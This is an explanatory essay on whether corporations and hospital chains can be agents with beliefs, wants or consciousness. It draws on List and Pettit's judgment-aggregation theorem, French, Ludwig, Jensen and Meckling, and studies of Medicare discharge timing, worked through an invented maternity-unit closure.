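# Do corporations and hospitals have minds, and what do they want?

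## The question, and the hospital chain as an example

People often speak of large organisations as though they had minds. They say that a company wants a bigger share of the market, or that a ministry knew about a problem and did nothing. Philosophers, economists and lawyers disagree over how literally to take these statements. Some hold that a well-organised group can have beliefs and goals of its own, which may differ from those of every member. Others hold that only people have minds, and that statements about what an organisation wants or knows are shorthand for what people do under rules and incentives. An organisation here is a group of people with positions, procedures and records that outlast any particular member. A corporation is an organisation that the law treats as a person, and a hospital chain is several hospitals under one owner or parent body, whether for-profit, nonprofit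 or public.

### An invented case

The following case is invented. A chain owns twelve hospitals. The smallest has a maternity unit where midwives deliver about 300 babies a year, and the unit has lost money three years running. Under a planning rule, whose author has since retired, any service that loses money for three years in a row goes on a closure list unless the regional division finds money to cover the loss. The finance staff apply the rule. The head of the division has a margin target to meet and does not find the money. The obstetricians, who belong to an independent practice, warn that they cannot cover every night. The closure reaches the board as one line in an annual budget, which the directors must accept or reject as a whole. They accept it, and the unit closes in June.

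Nearly all the nurses and midwives would rather have kept the maternity unit. So would five of the nine directors, though nobody asked them about the unit on its own. The finance staff had no view about maternity care, and the division head would have been just as happy to meet the target another way.

A newspaper would write that the chain wanted the unit closed, and its readers would understand. The grammar of that sentence doesn't settle whether the chain can want things, since the same newspaper can write that a storm closed the airport. But it would also be odd to say that nobody wanted the unit closed. The closure served an aim that runs through the chain's other decisions, and if an official had blocked it in June, managers would have tried again in the autumn, whereas a storm doesn't try again.

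### Four questions

Ordinary talk about a decision like this runs together four questions:

- Is the chain an agent, or only a setting in which many people act?
- What does it want?
- Does anything mental lie behind its behaviour, or only rules, incentives and the minds of individual people?
- Does it feel anything?

A lawsuit against HCA Healthcare shows how easily claims about a company's priorities blur with claims about its state of mind. In 2019 HCA, the largest for-profit hospital chain in the United States, bought Mission Hospital in Asheville, North Carolina. In December 2023 the state's attorney general sued the company over how it had run the hospital. *Patients as Stakeholders* (2026), by the law professor Isaac Buck, quotes the state's argument that HCA "apparently cares more about its profits than its patients". This could be a claim about priorities, meaning that the company's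 decisions favour profit when profit and care conflict. It could also be a claim about a state of mind, since "cares" suggests feeling, or a cold absence of it. Staffing records and budgets are good evidence about HCA's priorities but hardly any evidence about whether it feels anything.

### Belief, want and intention

Most philosophical work on organisations treats mental states as functional states, which are identified by their causes and effects, whatever they are made of. Christian List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, defines an agent in this way, as a system with states that represent how things are, states that represent how things are to be, and a capacity to act on the world in pursuit of the second in light of the first. Philosophers call the first kind of state beliefs and the second kind desires, or wants. An intention is also a functional state. It is a settled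 plan that ends deliberation for the time being and sets off the steps that carry it out.

The invented chain has candidates for a belief, a want and an intention. Its belief that births in the district are falling would be the forecast in its planning model, provided that managers staff and budget by it. A forecast they ignored would not count as a belief, even if it were official. The chain's want for a certain margin would be whatever keeps moving decisions towards that margin, year after year and across hospitals. Its intention to close the unit would be in the budget once the board had passed it, because managers would then cancel contracts and redirect ambulances without reconsidering the closure. How a group must be organised for these conditions to hold of the group itself is a separate question.

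Even if the chain meets the conditions for having a mind, we still don't know what it wants. It could have closed the unit because it wanted a higher margin, or because it wanted to avoid running a unit too small to be safe. The closure fits both explanations equally well. To tell them apart, we would have to look at other decisions, such as whether the chain closes a unit that is just as small but makes money.

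Suppose the other cases point to margin. On List's definition, agents have beliefs and desires, so there is something mental behind the chain's behaviour, in a thin sense. But the definition is very permissive. List grants that a thermostat might meet it, since it has a "belief" about the room's temperature, a "desire" about the target, and a way to act on the heating. He says this description achieves little, because a plain mechanical explanation is available. A sceptic can say the same of the chain, arguing that the planning rule, the division head's target and the vote on the budget leave nothing for a want to explain. List replies that some of the best theories in social science, including the economic theory of the firm, treat organisations as agents, and that we should provisionally take successful theories literally. Much of the dispute over organisational minds is about whether talk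 of the chain's wants explains anything that the rules and the people do not.

If the hospital chain is not an agent, that also settles the question of what it wants, because it has no wants of its own. We then have to go back to asking what the directors, the division head and the retired author of the rule wanted.

### Two kinds of consciousness

The word "consciousness" can refer to two things, one of which can occur without the other. A system has access consciousness when information is available to it for reasoning, reporting and controlling action. Phenomenal consciousness is felt experience; in Thomas Nagel's phrase, a being has it if there is "something that it is like" to be that being. List makes nearly the same distinction using David Chalmers's terms "awareness" and "experience".

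A hospital chain is a fair candidate for access consciousness. Once infection figures from each hospital reach the executives in a monthly report, the chain's managers can reason from them, pass them to a regulator and move staff because of them. A nurse's suspicion about a surgeon is conscious in the nurse, but the chain cannot use it until she reports it. A clear hospital example of phenomenal consciousness is the way labour pain feels to a patient. The people in a hospital clearly have such experiences, but it is doubtful whether the chain has any in addition to theirs.

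List argues that group agents can certainly have awareness. We can sensibly ask what the FBI was aware of during an investigation, and answer by finding out what information it held, could access and could report. But awareness in this sense does not imply experience. Nagel observed that one could ascribe functional and intentional states to robots that behaved like people but experienced nothing. Chalmers's "zombie", a being that functions exactly as a human does but feels nothing, illustrates the same point. The argument does not require zombies to exist. If the description of a zombie involves no contradiction, then even a complete account of how a system functions does not by itself entail that the system feels anything. So a hospital chain might know, want and intend things in the functional sense and still feel nothing when it closes a maternity unit, or at any other time. Theories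 of consciousness differ over what else a system would need in order to feel.

### How a chain is built

HCA Healthcare is a convenient real example because listed companies have to publish a long account of their business every year. According to its *Annual Report to Shareholders 2025*, the company ran 190 hospitals in 19 American states and England at the end of 2025 and had about 320,000 employees. It admitted 2.3 million patients that year and took in $75.6 billion.

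Few chains come near that size. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nearly 70% of hospitals now belong to a health system*, which draws on figures from the American Hospital Association, reports that 4,157 of 6,093 American hospitals belong to a system. Only six systems have 100 or more hospitals, and over half of all systems have 1,000 beds or fewer. The count includes systems with a single hospital, so it somewhat overstates how common chains are.

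The shareholders of a company like HCA elect a board of directors, and the board appoints the executives. Below the executives are regional layers, as the career of the chief operating officer, Jon Foster, shows. He ran a group of hospitals in Austin, then the Central and West Texas Division as well, then two larger regional "groups" in turn before he reached head office. Each general hospital has its own medical staff and a local board drawn from the community. Central units provide purchasing, accounting, computer systems, lawyers and auditors.

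HCA's hospitals belong to subsidiaries and partnerships, each subsidiary is a distinct legal entity, and the 320,000 employees work for affiliates of the parent company. The annual report uses "we" for the whole group. So if a hospital chain is an agent, it is probably not identical with any single legal person, and a company register will not show its boundaries.

Doctors make it even harder to say where the chain ends. HCA Healthcare employs some, but notes that physicians "are often not employees of the hospitals at which they practice". A licensed doctor applies to join a hospital's medical staff, and the staff and the hospital's board decide whether to admit them. Once admitted, the doctor may also practise at rival hospitals and may leave at any time. Some states forbid corporations not owned by physicians to employ physicians. Yet the hospital's income depends on the services these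 doctors order. In the invented case, the independent obstetricians helped bring about the closure, and it is far from obvious whether their reluctance to work more nights was part of the chain's deliberation or one of the circumstances it faced.

Payers outside the chain shape nearly everything in it. Private insurers and managed-care plans supplied 49 per cent of HCA's revenue in 2025. Another 45 per cent came through Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65, and Medicaid, the joint federal and state programme for people on low incomes, including the versions of each that private insurers run. For most inpatient stays, Medicare pays a fixed sum that depends on the diagnosis, so a longer stay usually costs the hospital money. Medicaid often pays less than the care costs. If most mothers in the invented unit had Medicaid, much of its loss would be due to a price the state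 had set. Lenders also constrain the chain. HCA owes $46.5 billion, and its main credit agreement requires it to maintain a set financial ratio.

Regulators also constrain hospital chains. States license hospitals, and some require a "certificate of need" before a chain may build or expand one. A hospital that loses its Medicare certification loses its Medicare income. Federal law requires hospitals that take part in Medicare to screen anyone who comes to the emergency room, and to stabilise or properly transfer those in an emergency, whether or not they can pay. So a chain that treats an uninsured patient at a loss may be obeying the law, and the treatment alone is weak evidence of what the chain wants.

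### Who may keep the surplus

Of the 5,121 community hospitals in the American Hospital Association's *Fast Facts on U.S. Hospitals, 2026* (2026), 58 per cent are nonprofit, 24 per cent are for-profit, and 18 per cent belong to state or local government. All three kinds can take in more than they spend, but they differ in who may have the surplus.

In a for-profit chain, the surplus belongs to the owners, who may take it as dividends or leave it in the business to grow. HCA Healthcare (2026) reported net income of $1.878 billion for the last quarter of 2025. A nonprofit can also make a profit, but it has no owners who may take the money and must use it for its charitable purpose. In return, it is exempt from most taxes. Buck cites an estimate that the exemption was worth $28 billion to American nonprofit hospitals in 2020, or 44 per cent of their net income. The same hospitals provided $16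 billion of charity care that year, though the hospital association counts community benefits much more broadly and arrives at nearly $130 billion. In a public hospital, any surplus stays with the public body that runs it, and taxpayers generally cover any losses.

The terms of the Mission Hospital sale reflected this difference. HCA paid about $1.5 billion for the nonprofit system that included Mission. The state's attorney general had to make sure that the price was fair and that charitable assets stayed charitable, so the net assets went to a new charity, the Dogwood Health Trust, while HCA took over the hospitals and their future earnings. The sale also changed how the hospitals were supervised. As Buck describes it, the attorney general watches over a nonprofit on the public's behalf, whereas a for-profit company answers first to its shareholders. The state was left with a contract in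 which HCA promised not to discontinue certain services for ten years.

The later lawsuit was about that promise and resembles the invented maternity case. HCA had never asked to discontinue a protected service, but critics said staff cuts had restricted some services so severely that they had in effect ceased. HCA answered that it had promised only to keep facilities, staff and equipment available to doctors who wished to use them, and that the contract did not specify the quantity or quality of care. If the critics are right, a chain can close a service without anyone deciding to.

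### Why hospitals make a good test

The hospital chain HCA opens its annual report with a commitment to "the care and improvement of human life"; some pages later, its business strategy adds long-term value for stockholders. We might expect a paint company's declared purpose and its financial interests to favor the same decisions most of the time. In a hospital, the two can conflict over a single ward, and the chain's decision is then some evidence of which aim it gives more weight.

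A hospital chain's attention to margin does not show that it wants money for its own sake, because every hospital needs payments to stay open. A charity that cannot pay its nurses will close, just as a company would. The chain may want money as a means of survival.

Ownership helps to separate the two, because it varies while the work stays much the same. For-profit and nonprofit hospitals both deliver babies and set bones, and they do so for broadly similar payers. In figures that Buck cites, Medicare covers 34.2 per cent of patients at nonprofit hospitals and 33.1 per cent at for-profit ones, and Medicaid covers 9.4 and 9.1 per cent. Patients do not seem to choose hospitals by owner either. In a survey, fewer than half of those who knew a local hospital could name its ownership type correctly. If the two kinds of hospital still behave differently, the right to keep the surplus is a plausible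 but unproven cause. Nobody assigns owners to hospitals at random, and a chain that chooses its towns carefully will differ from its neighbours for reasons unrelated to what it wants once it is there.

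## When an organisation counts as an agent

Comparing hospitals with different owners can show what a chain wants only if a chain can want things. List and his fellow philosopher Philip Pettit have worked out in detail when a group can. They start from List's general definition of an agent, which is meant to fit a person, a dog or a robot. An agent has beliefs, has wants and can act on both, and a group that meets these three conditions is a group agent.

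A group's beliefs and wants are its own only if they shape its decisions more or less regardless of who holds which post. In the invented hospital chain, a new manager who privately expects a baby boom still budgets by the chain's forecast of falling births, because the finance office sends back any plan that uses another figure. The chain can act on the forecast because its managers can hire, build, sign contracts and close wards in its name.

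The states also have to be consistent with one another. If one set of records classed the maternity unit as safe and another as unsafe, and different managers acted on each, nobody could say what the chain believed about the unit, and the managers would spend much of their time undoing each other's work.

### Crowds, markets and joint actions

List gives the people shopping in a supermarket at a given moment as an example of a group that fails the conditions. Each shopper has beliefs and wants, but nothing combines them into a view the shoppers hold as a group or a plan they carry out together. The same is true of the people in an emergency department's waiting room. If the fire alarm rings, they will all head for the doors, and what each person wants completely explains why.

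A market is harder to tell from an agent. In the market for temporary nurses, the hourly rate rises when nurses are scarce, so it carries information about supply, and hospitals and nurses respond to it. But nothing in the market represents a target rate for the market as a whole. After a shock, the rate may return to its old level much as a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl, even though each buyer and seller is only looking for a good deal. By contrast, the hospital chain has a written margin target, and its managers compare results with it and change course when the results fall short.

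In a joint action, people intend to do something together. List mentions going for a walk or carrying a piano downstairs, and a surgical team removing an appendix would also fit. The team's members need intentions that mesh, but each intention belongs to a person, and we can understand the operation without supposing that the team has beliefs and wants of its own. List argues that joint action is not enough to create a group agent and isn't logically required for one. The maternity closure shows how an organisation can act without joint action by its members. The finance staff applied a rule and the directors passed a budget, which they could do without any shared intention to close the unit.

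Joint action may still matter to how group agents begin. Pettit holds that a set of people becomes a group agent by undertaking to reason at the collective level. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, asks how they could do this together unless they were already an agent. The difference between joint action and group agency suggests an answer. The founders of a hospital can draw up its constitution as friends carry a piano, each with her own intentions. The group agent exists only later, once people make decisions by the constitution.

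### French's internal decision structure

The American philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that corporations act intentionally because of how they make decisions. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) summarises his argument. A corporation has what French called an internal decision structure, which consists of an organisational flow chart that lays out the positions and who answers to whom, and a set of rules that determine which acts, by people in which positions, count as the corporation's decision. Together, the chart and the rules turn the intentions and acts of many people into a single corporate decision.

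Because of this structure, two descriptions of the same event can both be true. When the nine directors of the invented chain raise their hands to vote for a budget, nine people are moving their arms and the chain is adopting a budget. If the same nine agreed over dinner that the maternity unit should close, the chain would not have decided anything, because they would not have been meeting as a board.

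The structure also gave French a way to separate corporations from mobs. In a chapter of his later book on crowds and corporations, he held that corporations are moral persons and that a lynch mob is only an aggregate. Pfeiffer (1990), in *The central distinction in the theory of corporate moral personhood*, objected that the difference is one of degree. Some mobs have leaders and customs, and a hospital in the middle of a chaotic merger may have no working chain of command. This is awkward for French if moral personhood is all or nothing, but much less so for List and Pettit, whose conditions allow for agents of very different sophistication. They can accept that a weekly clinic with a small budget and a habit of keeping minutes might be a borderline case.

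Fourie considers the business ethicist Manuel Velasquez's objection the strongest that French's view has met. Velasquez argued that a corporation's actions always originate in its members. The corporation may shape their intentions, but it only carries them out. In his view, only individual people literally have intentions, because only they have conscious minds to hold them.

French's structure does not by itself answer Velasquez. It explains how people's acts become official acts of the chain, but the chain's decision could still be nothing more than its members' own view. (An official chart may also be a poor guide to who really decides.) To show that the decision is more than that, a realist about group agents would need a case in which the group's view is not the view of its members.

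### Three directors and one maternity unit

Suppose that the board of the invented chain hands maternity closures to a committee of three directors, A, B and C, and gives them a rule. They are to close a unit if (p) it cannot be staffed safely and (q) its patients can reach another unit in time. If either condition fails, the unit stays open. The directors study the evidence and come to these views:

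| | p: cannot be staffed safely | q: patients can reach another unit in time | Close the unit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three directors accept p, two accept q, and two reject the closure that p and q together require. The majority's judgments are therefore inconsistent with the rule, even though each director reasons correctly from it and her own judgments.

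If the committee votes only on the conclusion, the unit stays open by two votes to one. If it votes on each premise and applies the rule to the results, it accepts p and q, and the unit closes. The unit and the members' opinions are the same in both cases, and only the procedure differs.

Legal scholars noticed this pattern in courts with several judges. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) give the example of three judges who must find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. The judges' votes split in the same way as the three directors' votes. List and Pettit call the general problem the discursive dilemma, because it can arise wherever people reason together about connected questions. Another of their examples is more extreme than the maternity case. Three workers consider giving up a pay rise to pay for a guard against electrocution.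 Each worker thinks a different one of the three conditions for the sacrifice fails. All three therefore oppose the sacrifice, but majority votes on the conditions would commit them to it.

Voting on the conclusion leaves the chain with no reasons to give for its decision, even though it may look like the democratic choice. If a regulator asks why the unit is still open, the chain can't answer that the unit is safely staffed, because most of the committee thinks it isn't, or that the nearest alternative is too far away, because most of the committee thinks it is near enough. The committee could restore consistency by keeping the unit open and reversing one of its majority views, for instance by concluding that patients cannot reach another unit after all, but that would overrule the two directors who think they can.

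An organisation can run into the same trouble when it makes its judgments months apart. List and Pettit imagine a political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June, and in September has to take a view on cutting other spending. Similarly, a hospital chain could tell a licensing authority in January that a maternity unit cannot be staffed safely, tell an ambulance service in June that another unit is close enough, and consider closing the first in September. With both earlier judgments on record, the chain would have to follow them or revise one, whatever the people deciding in September think about the closure.

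### The impossibility theorem

Majority voting is only one procedure, and the committee might hope to find a better one. List and Pettit proved that a large family of procedures has the same trouble. They require the group's judgments to be as orderly as those of a rational member:

- The judgments are complete, meaning that for every proposition on the agenda the group accepts either that proposition or its negation.
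- The judgments are consistent, meaning that the group never accepts both a proposition and its negation.
- The judgments are deductively closed, meaning that the group also accepts any proposition on the agenda that follows logically from what it accepts.

They then set three conditions on the procedure that produces these judgments:

- Universal domain: the procedure works for every possible combination of members' judgments, provided that each member's own judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
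- Anonymity: if members swap judgments with one another, the result stays the same, so nobody's opinion has special weight.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

According to the theorem, no procedure meets all six requirements when a group has two or more members and its agenda includes at least two logically independent propositions, the statement that both are true, and the denial of that statement.

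The example of the three directors shows why. Two accept p, two accept q, and two accept that p and q are not both true. Under anonymity and systematicity, whether the committee accepts a proposition can depend only on how many directors accept it, so the committee must accept all three propositions or none.

If the committee accepts all three, it has accepted both p and q, so deductive closure commits it to "p and q". This contradicts its judgment that they are not both true. If it accepts none of the three, it has not accepted that p and q are not both true, so completeness requires it to accept "p and q". But p follows from "p and q", and the committee did not accept p. Neither option works, and the argument does not depend on majority rule, so it also covers a committee that requires unanimity or a two-thirds vote.

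Larger committees can have the same problem. We can add directors in pairs, one who accepts both p and q and one who rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter and one opponent for each of the three propositions, so the majorities don't change. For committees with an even number of members, List and Pettit construct a tie between "p and q" and its negation, so the committee has to accept both or neither.

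List and Pettit's theorem concerns judgments about what is true, whereas Kenneth Arrow's earlier and more famous theorem concerns rankings of options, where majority preferences can form a cycle. The most debatable condition in List and Pettit's theorem is systematicity, which they admit is demanding. The directors might reasonably think that a conclusion deserves different treatment from the evidence for it. Not all later results rely on the same conditions. In *Propositionwise judgment aggregation* (2009), Dietrich and List use requirements modelled on Arrow's, including that no single member dictates the outcome and that the group keeps any judgment its members all share. Whether a procedure can meet those requirements depends on how the propositions on the agenda are connected.

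Real organisations form coherent judgments by giving up one of the requirements. They can drop anonymity by letting one person, or a few, settle hard cases. List and Pettit think that many corporate bodies do this implicitly, since their directors have authority to keep the body's positions coherent unless shareholders revolt. If a single director decides everything, the group's judgments will be perfectly coherent, but the group will look more like her puppet than an agent.

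Voting on the premises gives up systematicity. It works well when everybody agrees on what the premises are, such as when the board has written them into a rule. Without such a rule, one director may start from the staffing figures and conclude that the maternity unit should close, while another starts from the belief that the town must keep the unit and concludes that the staffing problem must be solvable.

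A group can also avoid inconsistency by giving up completeness and accepting only what nearly everybody accepts. With three questions on the agenda, requiring more than two-thirds of the members to support each judgment guarantees consistency. A committee of three would then need unanimity, and with the votes in the table it would reach no view on p, q or closure. List and Pettit observe that most groups working this way would get nothing done.

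Discussion can also bring members' views closer together, so that the awkward combinations never come up. Majority voting gives consistent results if an odd number of directors can stand in a line so that, on each question, everyone who says yes is at one end and everyone who says no is at the other. The director in the middle then agrees with every majority, so the majority judgments are consistent because hers are. A, B and C cannot form such a line. Putting A between the other two works for p and for q, but on closure A's yes then has a no on either side.

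Groups could in principle also give up consistency or deductive closure, but List and Pettit think the resulting judgments would be too irrational to guide action.

### What follows for group agents

The theorem matters to the debate about group agents because an agent has to act on its judgments, and it can't do that well if they contradict each other. An organisation that keeps its judgments coherent whatever its members think cannot always take each judgment from the members' opinions on that same proposition. If the committee votes on the premises, the chain's position is that the unit should close, even though two of the three directors think it should stay open. So the simplest reduction of group beliefs to individual ones, that the chain believes whatever most of the responsible people believe, is wrong for a well-run chain.

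More ambitious reductions are still possible, because the theorem is compatible with the members' judgments and the rules together determining everything the group accepts. Anyone who knows the procedure and how each director votes on p and on q can work out, without crediting the committee with a mind, that the unit will close.

The theorem also does not show that any organisation meets the conditions for agency. A computer program could collect three strangers' answers to a questionnaire, apply premise voting and print a consistent set of conclusions without the strangers becoming an agent. Nor does the theorem show how often boards face combinations like the one in the table, and many boards may agree so closely that they never do.

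### List's argument from social science

For the claim that group agents really exist, List relies on his appeal to successful social science, which has two premises.

The first premise is that our best social-scientific theories of some phenomena treat certain groups as agents with beliefs and desires. This is an empirical claim about what the theories contain. List's main example is the behaviour of firms in a market. An economist studying two rival hospital chains in one city may model them as two players, each setting its prices based on what it expects the other to do. List adds that corporations often fit the economists' picture of a rational maximiser better than most people do.

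An intermediate step in the argument uses the philosopher W. V. Quine's standard that a theory is committed to whatever must exist for it to be true. An economist's theory that is true only if chains have aims and expectations is therefore committed to the existence of such chains.

The second premise is that we should accept what our best theories are committed to, unless we find a good reason not to. List recommends this attitude for every field. The conclusion is that we should provisionally accept that group agents exist. List considers this a cautious form of realism. He adds that we still have to look inside organisations to find the mechanisms that make them work as agents.

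The argument is weakest where a theory uses a group agent merely as a convenience. Economists write about a "representative consumer" whose purchases stand in for those of a whole population, and nobody infers that this consumer exists. So group agents must be necessary to good theories, not just mentioned in them. Fourie reports that List makes this stronger claim in other work, saying that without group agents, social scientists could not make sense of how firms, courts and states behave.

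Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, rejects the stronger claim. He accepts that group agency can be a useful fiction, but he argues that List and Pettit underestimate how much members act strategically towards one another. Suppose the three directors vote on the premises and director B badly wants the unit to stay open. If she votes honestly, p and q both pass and the unit closes. If she votes against p, even though she believes it, p fails by two votes to one and the unit stays open. An observer who applies the procedure to the directors' real opinions will wrongly predict closure, but can predict the right result by considering what B wants and what her vote can achieve.

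The illustration is convincing for a committee of three, but less so for what happens afterwards in a large organisation. Once B's manoeuvre has succeeded, the minutes record that the unit can be staffed safely. Managers who have never met her draw up rosters on that basis and turn down requests for extra midwives. B's manoeuvre explains how the chain came to have this belief, and the belief, which most of the committee does not share, explains what the managers do next. Moen could reply that the managers' own beliefs and incentives explain their conduct just as well. If he is right, the first premise of List's argument is in doubt, because theories that mention only individuals would explain as much.

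### Ludwig's reduction to individuals

A corporation looks most independent of people when we watch it over decades, because its structure persists while one generation of staff replaces another. This can lead us to say that the corporation has beliefs and goals that no one in it has. In *Do corporations have minds of their own?*, Kirk Ludwig (2017) gives a deflationary account that tries to explain this way of talking without supposing that there is a corporate mind.

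Ludwig builds the account from roles. A banknote is money because people collectively accept it as money, and philosophers call a function that depends on such acceptance a status function. Ludwig treats a position in an institution as a special sort of status function, which he calls a status role. People collectively accept that whoever holds the position has a certain function, and the holder carries it out partly through her own intentional actions in the role.

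The maternity closure fits this account well. The head of the regional division can withhold money from the unit because other people accept that the holder of her post may do so, and withholding it is her own intentional act. The planning rule still applies after its author's career has ended because the current finance staff accept it. On this account, "the chain closed the unit" describes what a number of people did in positions that they and others recognise. The chain seems to have a will that lasts longer than its staff because the positions remain when people leave, and each new holder has a will of her own.

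List and Pettit's theorem does not refute this. Ludwig's account already includes roles and rules, and premise voting is one more rule that people accept, so he need not say that the chain believes whatever most of its members believe.

Realists can do better by accepting Ludwig's description and denying that it removes the agent. List's conditions concern how a system works, and this system may work through a network of accepted roles. A complete account of a dog's nerve cells would not show that the dog wants nothing. A realist can also argue that describing each role separately makes some patterns hard to see. If the chain replaced every division head and rewrote the planning rule, but small unprofitable units kept closing at the same rate, Ludwig could explain each closure, but he would need a new account of different people each time. The realist could explain all the closures by saying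 that the chain wants a certain margin.

In *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, Pettit (2014) argues against three groups of opponents of realism. The first group takes talk of group agency as metaphor, the second holds that the agency really belongs to one or more individuals, and the third holds that a theory of the social world can do without group agents. Ludwig seems closest to the second view. His reduction may well be correct about what a chain consists of, and List could agree with most of it. They disagree about whether a thing made of people in accepted roles can have wants in addition to theirs, and listing the roles cannot settle that.

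### The firm as a nexus of contracts

In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) give an economic reason to doubt that firms are agents. They argue that most organisations, including hospitals, are legal fictions that serve as a nexus, or meeting point, for contracts among individuals. On this view, employees, suppliers, lenders and customers each bargain for their own ends, and the firm's behaviour is the balance that results. Jensen and Meckling compare this to the behaviour of a market, and remark that we often make the mistake of treating organisations as persons but rarely make it with the wheat market.

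Jensen and Meckling use the word "agent" differently from List, to mean someone who is engaged by another person, the principal, to act on her behalf and has some power to decide. If both pursue their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. The principal can spend money on monitoring, which for Jensen and Meckling includes budget restrictions, pay policies and operating rules. The agent can also spend money on guarantees of good behaviour. Some loss to the principal usually remains, and Jensen and Meckling define "agency costs" as this loss plus the spending on monitoring and guarantees.

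The invented closure is easy to describe in these terms. The planning rule and the division head's margin target are monitoring devices that people higher up use to try to control what people lower down do with the money. The obstetricians' contract lets them refuse extra nights, and the state sets the price Medicaid pays. Together, these bargains lead to the unit closing, even if neither the chain nor any person wanted it closed.

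A realist can reply to the comparison with markets by pointing to the conditions for agency. A hospital chain has a budget, a forecast that its staff must use, and an office that checks results against a target, while the wheat market has none of these. Contracts may explain why staff maintain them, just as wages explain why a clerk updates a ledger, but the chain still uses them to make decisions. Jensen and Meckling prefer to emphasise contracts, but they also mention Ronald Coase's older view that a firm covers the range of activity in which authority and direction replace market exchange. If Coase was even partly right, a firm differs internally from a market in a way that helps it meet List's conditions.

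The legal fiction supports realism less than it might seem to, because a firm can be a party to contracts without being an agent in List's sense. Jensen and Meckling describe the contracts as running between the firm and the people who supply labour, materials and money, which makes the firm a party to every one. But a shell company with no staff and one bank account can also be a party to a contract, and nobody needs to credit it with beliefs.

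The nexus view is also a problem for the first premise of List's argument, because his main example of a successful theory that treats groups as agents is the economic theory of the firm. Jensen and Meckling complain that this theory is actually a theory of markets in which the firm is a "black box" that maximises profit, and that it does not explain how the conflicting aims of the people inside produce that result. So economists have not agreed that the best theory of firms treats them as agents. List can answer that his premise requires only that some of the best theories of some phenomena treat groups as agents. An economist predicting how two chains will price hip replacements may do well to treat each chain as a single player, while an economist designing an executive's pay has to consider the people inside the firm. This answer is reasonable, but it makes his conclusion depend on whether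 models of individuals could eventually replace the single-player models without loss.

Jensen and Meckling conclude that it makes little or no sense to separate what is inside a firm from what is outside it. The doctors who also practise at rival hospitals give this claim some support. Realists can draw a rough boundary by function, including the people whose judgments feed into the chain's forecasts and decisions and the people who carry those decisions out. The finance staff would be inside, and the state officials who set Medicaid's prices would be outside. The independent obstetricians would be near the boundary, but unclear cases like theirs do not show that nothing falls inside it.

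## Mental states, or only rules and incentives

Ludwig explains what an organisation does by the positions people hold in it, and Jensen and Meckling by the bargains people strike. A sceptic about organisational minds can build a general argument from the two:

1. The rules an organisation follows and the payments it faces are enough to predict what it does.
2. Individual people apply the rules and respond to the payments, and nothing else in the organisation acts.
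3. We should credit something with mental states only if they explain behaviour that we could not explain without them.
4. So we have no reason to credit organisations with mental states.

Someone who takes this deflationary view can grant that a hospital chain behaves in an orderly, even purposeful way. But once we know about the planning rule, the margin target and the budget vote in the invented case, it is hard to see what is left for the chain's wants to explain.

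Almost all realists accept that an organisation acts only through people. The dispute is over how much of its behaviour can be predicted from rules and payments, and whether such predictions make its mental states redundant.

### A payment rule that moves patients

American long-term care hospitals provide a strong case for explaining hospitals' behavior by rules and incentives. They treat people who need hospital care for weeks, such as patients who can't yet breathe without a ventilator. Since October 2002, Medicare has paid these hospitals a fixed sum per stay that depends on the diagnosis. But it pays much less if the patient leaves before a threshold day, set at five-sixths of the average stay for that diagnosis. After the threshold the payment stops growing, except in unusually expensive cases, so each further day only adds to the hospital's costs. A hospital that cared only about money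 would keep patients until the threshold and discharge them soon afterwards.

Einav, Finkelstein and Mahoney (2018), in *Provider Incentives and Healthcare Costs*, compared the timing of discharges with these thresholds. The payment jumped by about $13,500 on the threshold day, and discharges rose substantially just after it. Discharges showed no such pattern under the older payment system, which had no jump. The extra patients who left after the threshold were relatively healthy, which suggests that some could have left earlier. The economists found no compelling evidence that the timing affected how many patients died. They estimated that a different payment schedule could save Medicare about $2,100 per admission without leaving the hospitals worse off.

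Eliason, Grieco and colleagues (2018) found the same clustering in *Strategic Patient Discharge*. The pattern is hard to explain medically, because patients have no reason to recover on the day set by a payment formula. But someone could have predicted it from the payment schedule alone, without reading a mission statement or asking a doctor's opinion.

### An incentive needs an aim

That prediction tacitly assumes that whoever times the discharges prefers more money to less. If nobody and nothing in the hospital had that preference, Medicare could double the jump in payment without changing when any patient was discharged. An incentive can only influence something that already has an aim, so we still have to ask whose aim produced the clustering.

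The motive behind the clustered discharges might have belonged to the doctors who signed the orders, if they wanted to please the management, or to an administrator with a bonus, or to the owners. It might also have belonged to the hospital, if a revenue target produced the clustering regardless of who held those jobs. The discharges would cluster in much the same way in every case.

Eliason and colleagues also found that discharges just after the threshold were more common at for-profit hospitals, at hospitals that leading chains had acquired, and at those that shared a site with another hospital. All the hospitals faced Medicare's schedule, so we cannot predict what each one did from the schedule alone.

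A sceptic can repair the first premise by counting a chain's internal targets and bonuses among its "rules and payments". The prediction then improves, but the conclusion follows less easily, because realists think a chain's want for revenue may simply consist of a target that its staff compare with results and act on. They can agree that the target explains the chain's behaviour and still say that the chain wants revenue, much as we can explain a patient's drinking by her brain cells and still say that she was thirsty.

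### The puppet objection

We might instead doubt that the aim is the organisation's own, because so much of what it does depends on outside forces. Hess (2014), in *The free will of corporations (and other collectives)*, discusses the objection that corporations are "effectively puppets, dancing on strings controlled by external forces". For a hospital chain, those forces might include Medicare, lenders, regulators and competition. Cardiff University's *Corporations* notes that Marxist-inspired accounts of business and mainstream economics both treat market competition as forcing firms to pursue profit, but it argues that this view underestimates the range of purposes a corporation can have.

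Hess answers that some corporations act from their own "actional springs", a phrase she takes from the philosopher Ishtiyaque Haji. She means that such a corporation acts on its own commitments and can respond to reasons. *Corporate Crocodile Tears?* (Björnsson and Hess 2017) illustrates this with Acme, an invented maker of industrial chemicals that is committed to making a profit and to protecting the environment. If the clean way of making a new product turns out to be very expensive, Acme's directors may vote to weaken the environmental commitment, even if they all personally care about the environment, because they reason from Acme's commitments, among which profit ranks higher.

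The high cost is an outside force, but it doesn't determine the company's decision. A company that ranked the environment first would have dropped the product. Similarly, low Medicaid payments put pressure on every hospital with a maternity unit, but some hospitals close the unit while others pay for it with profits from surgery.

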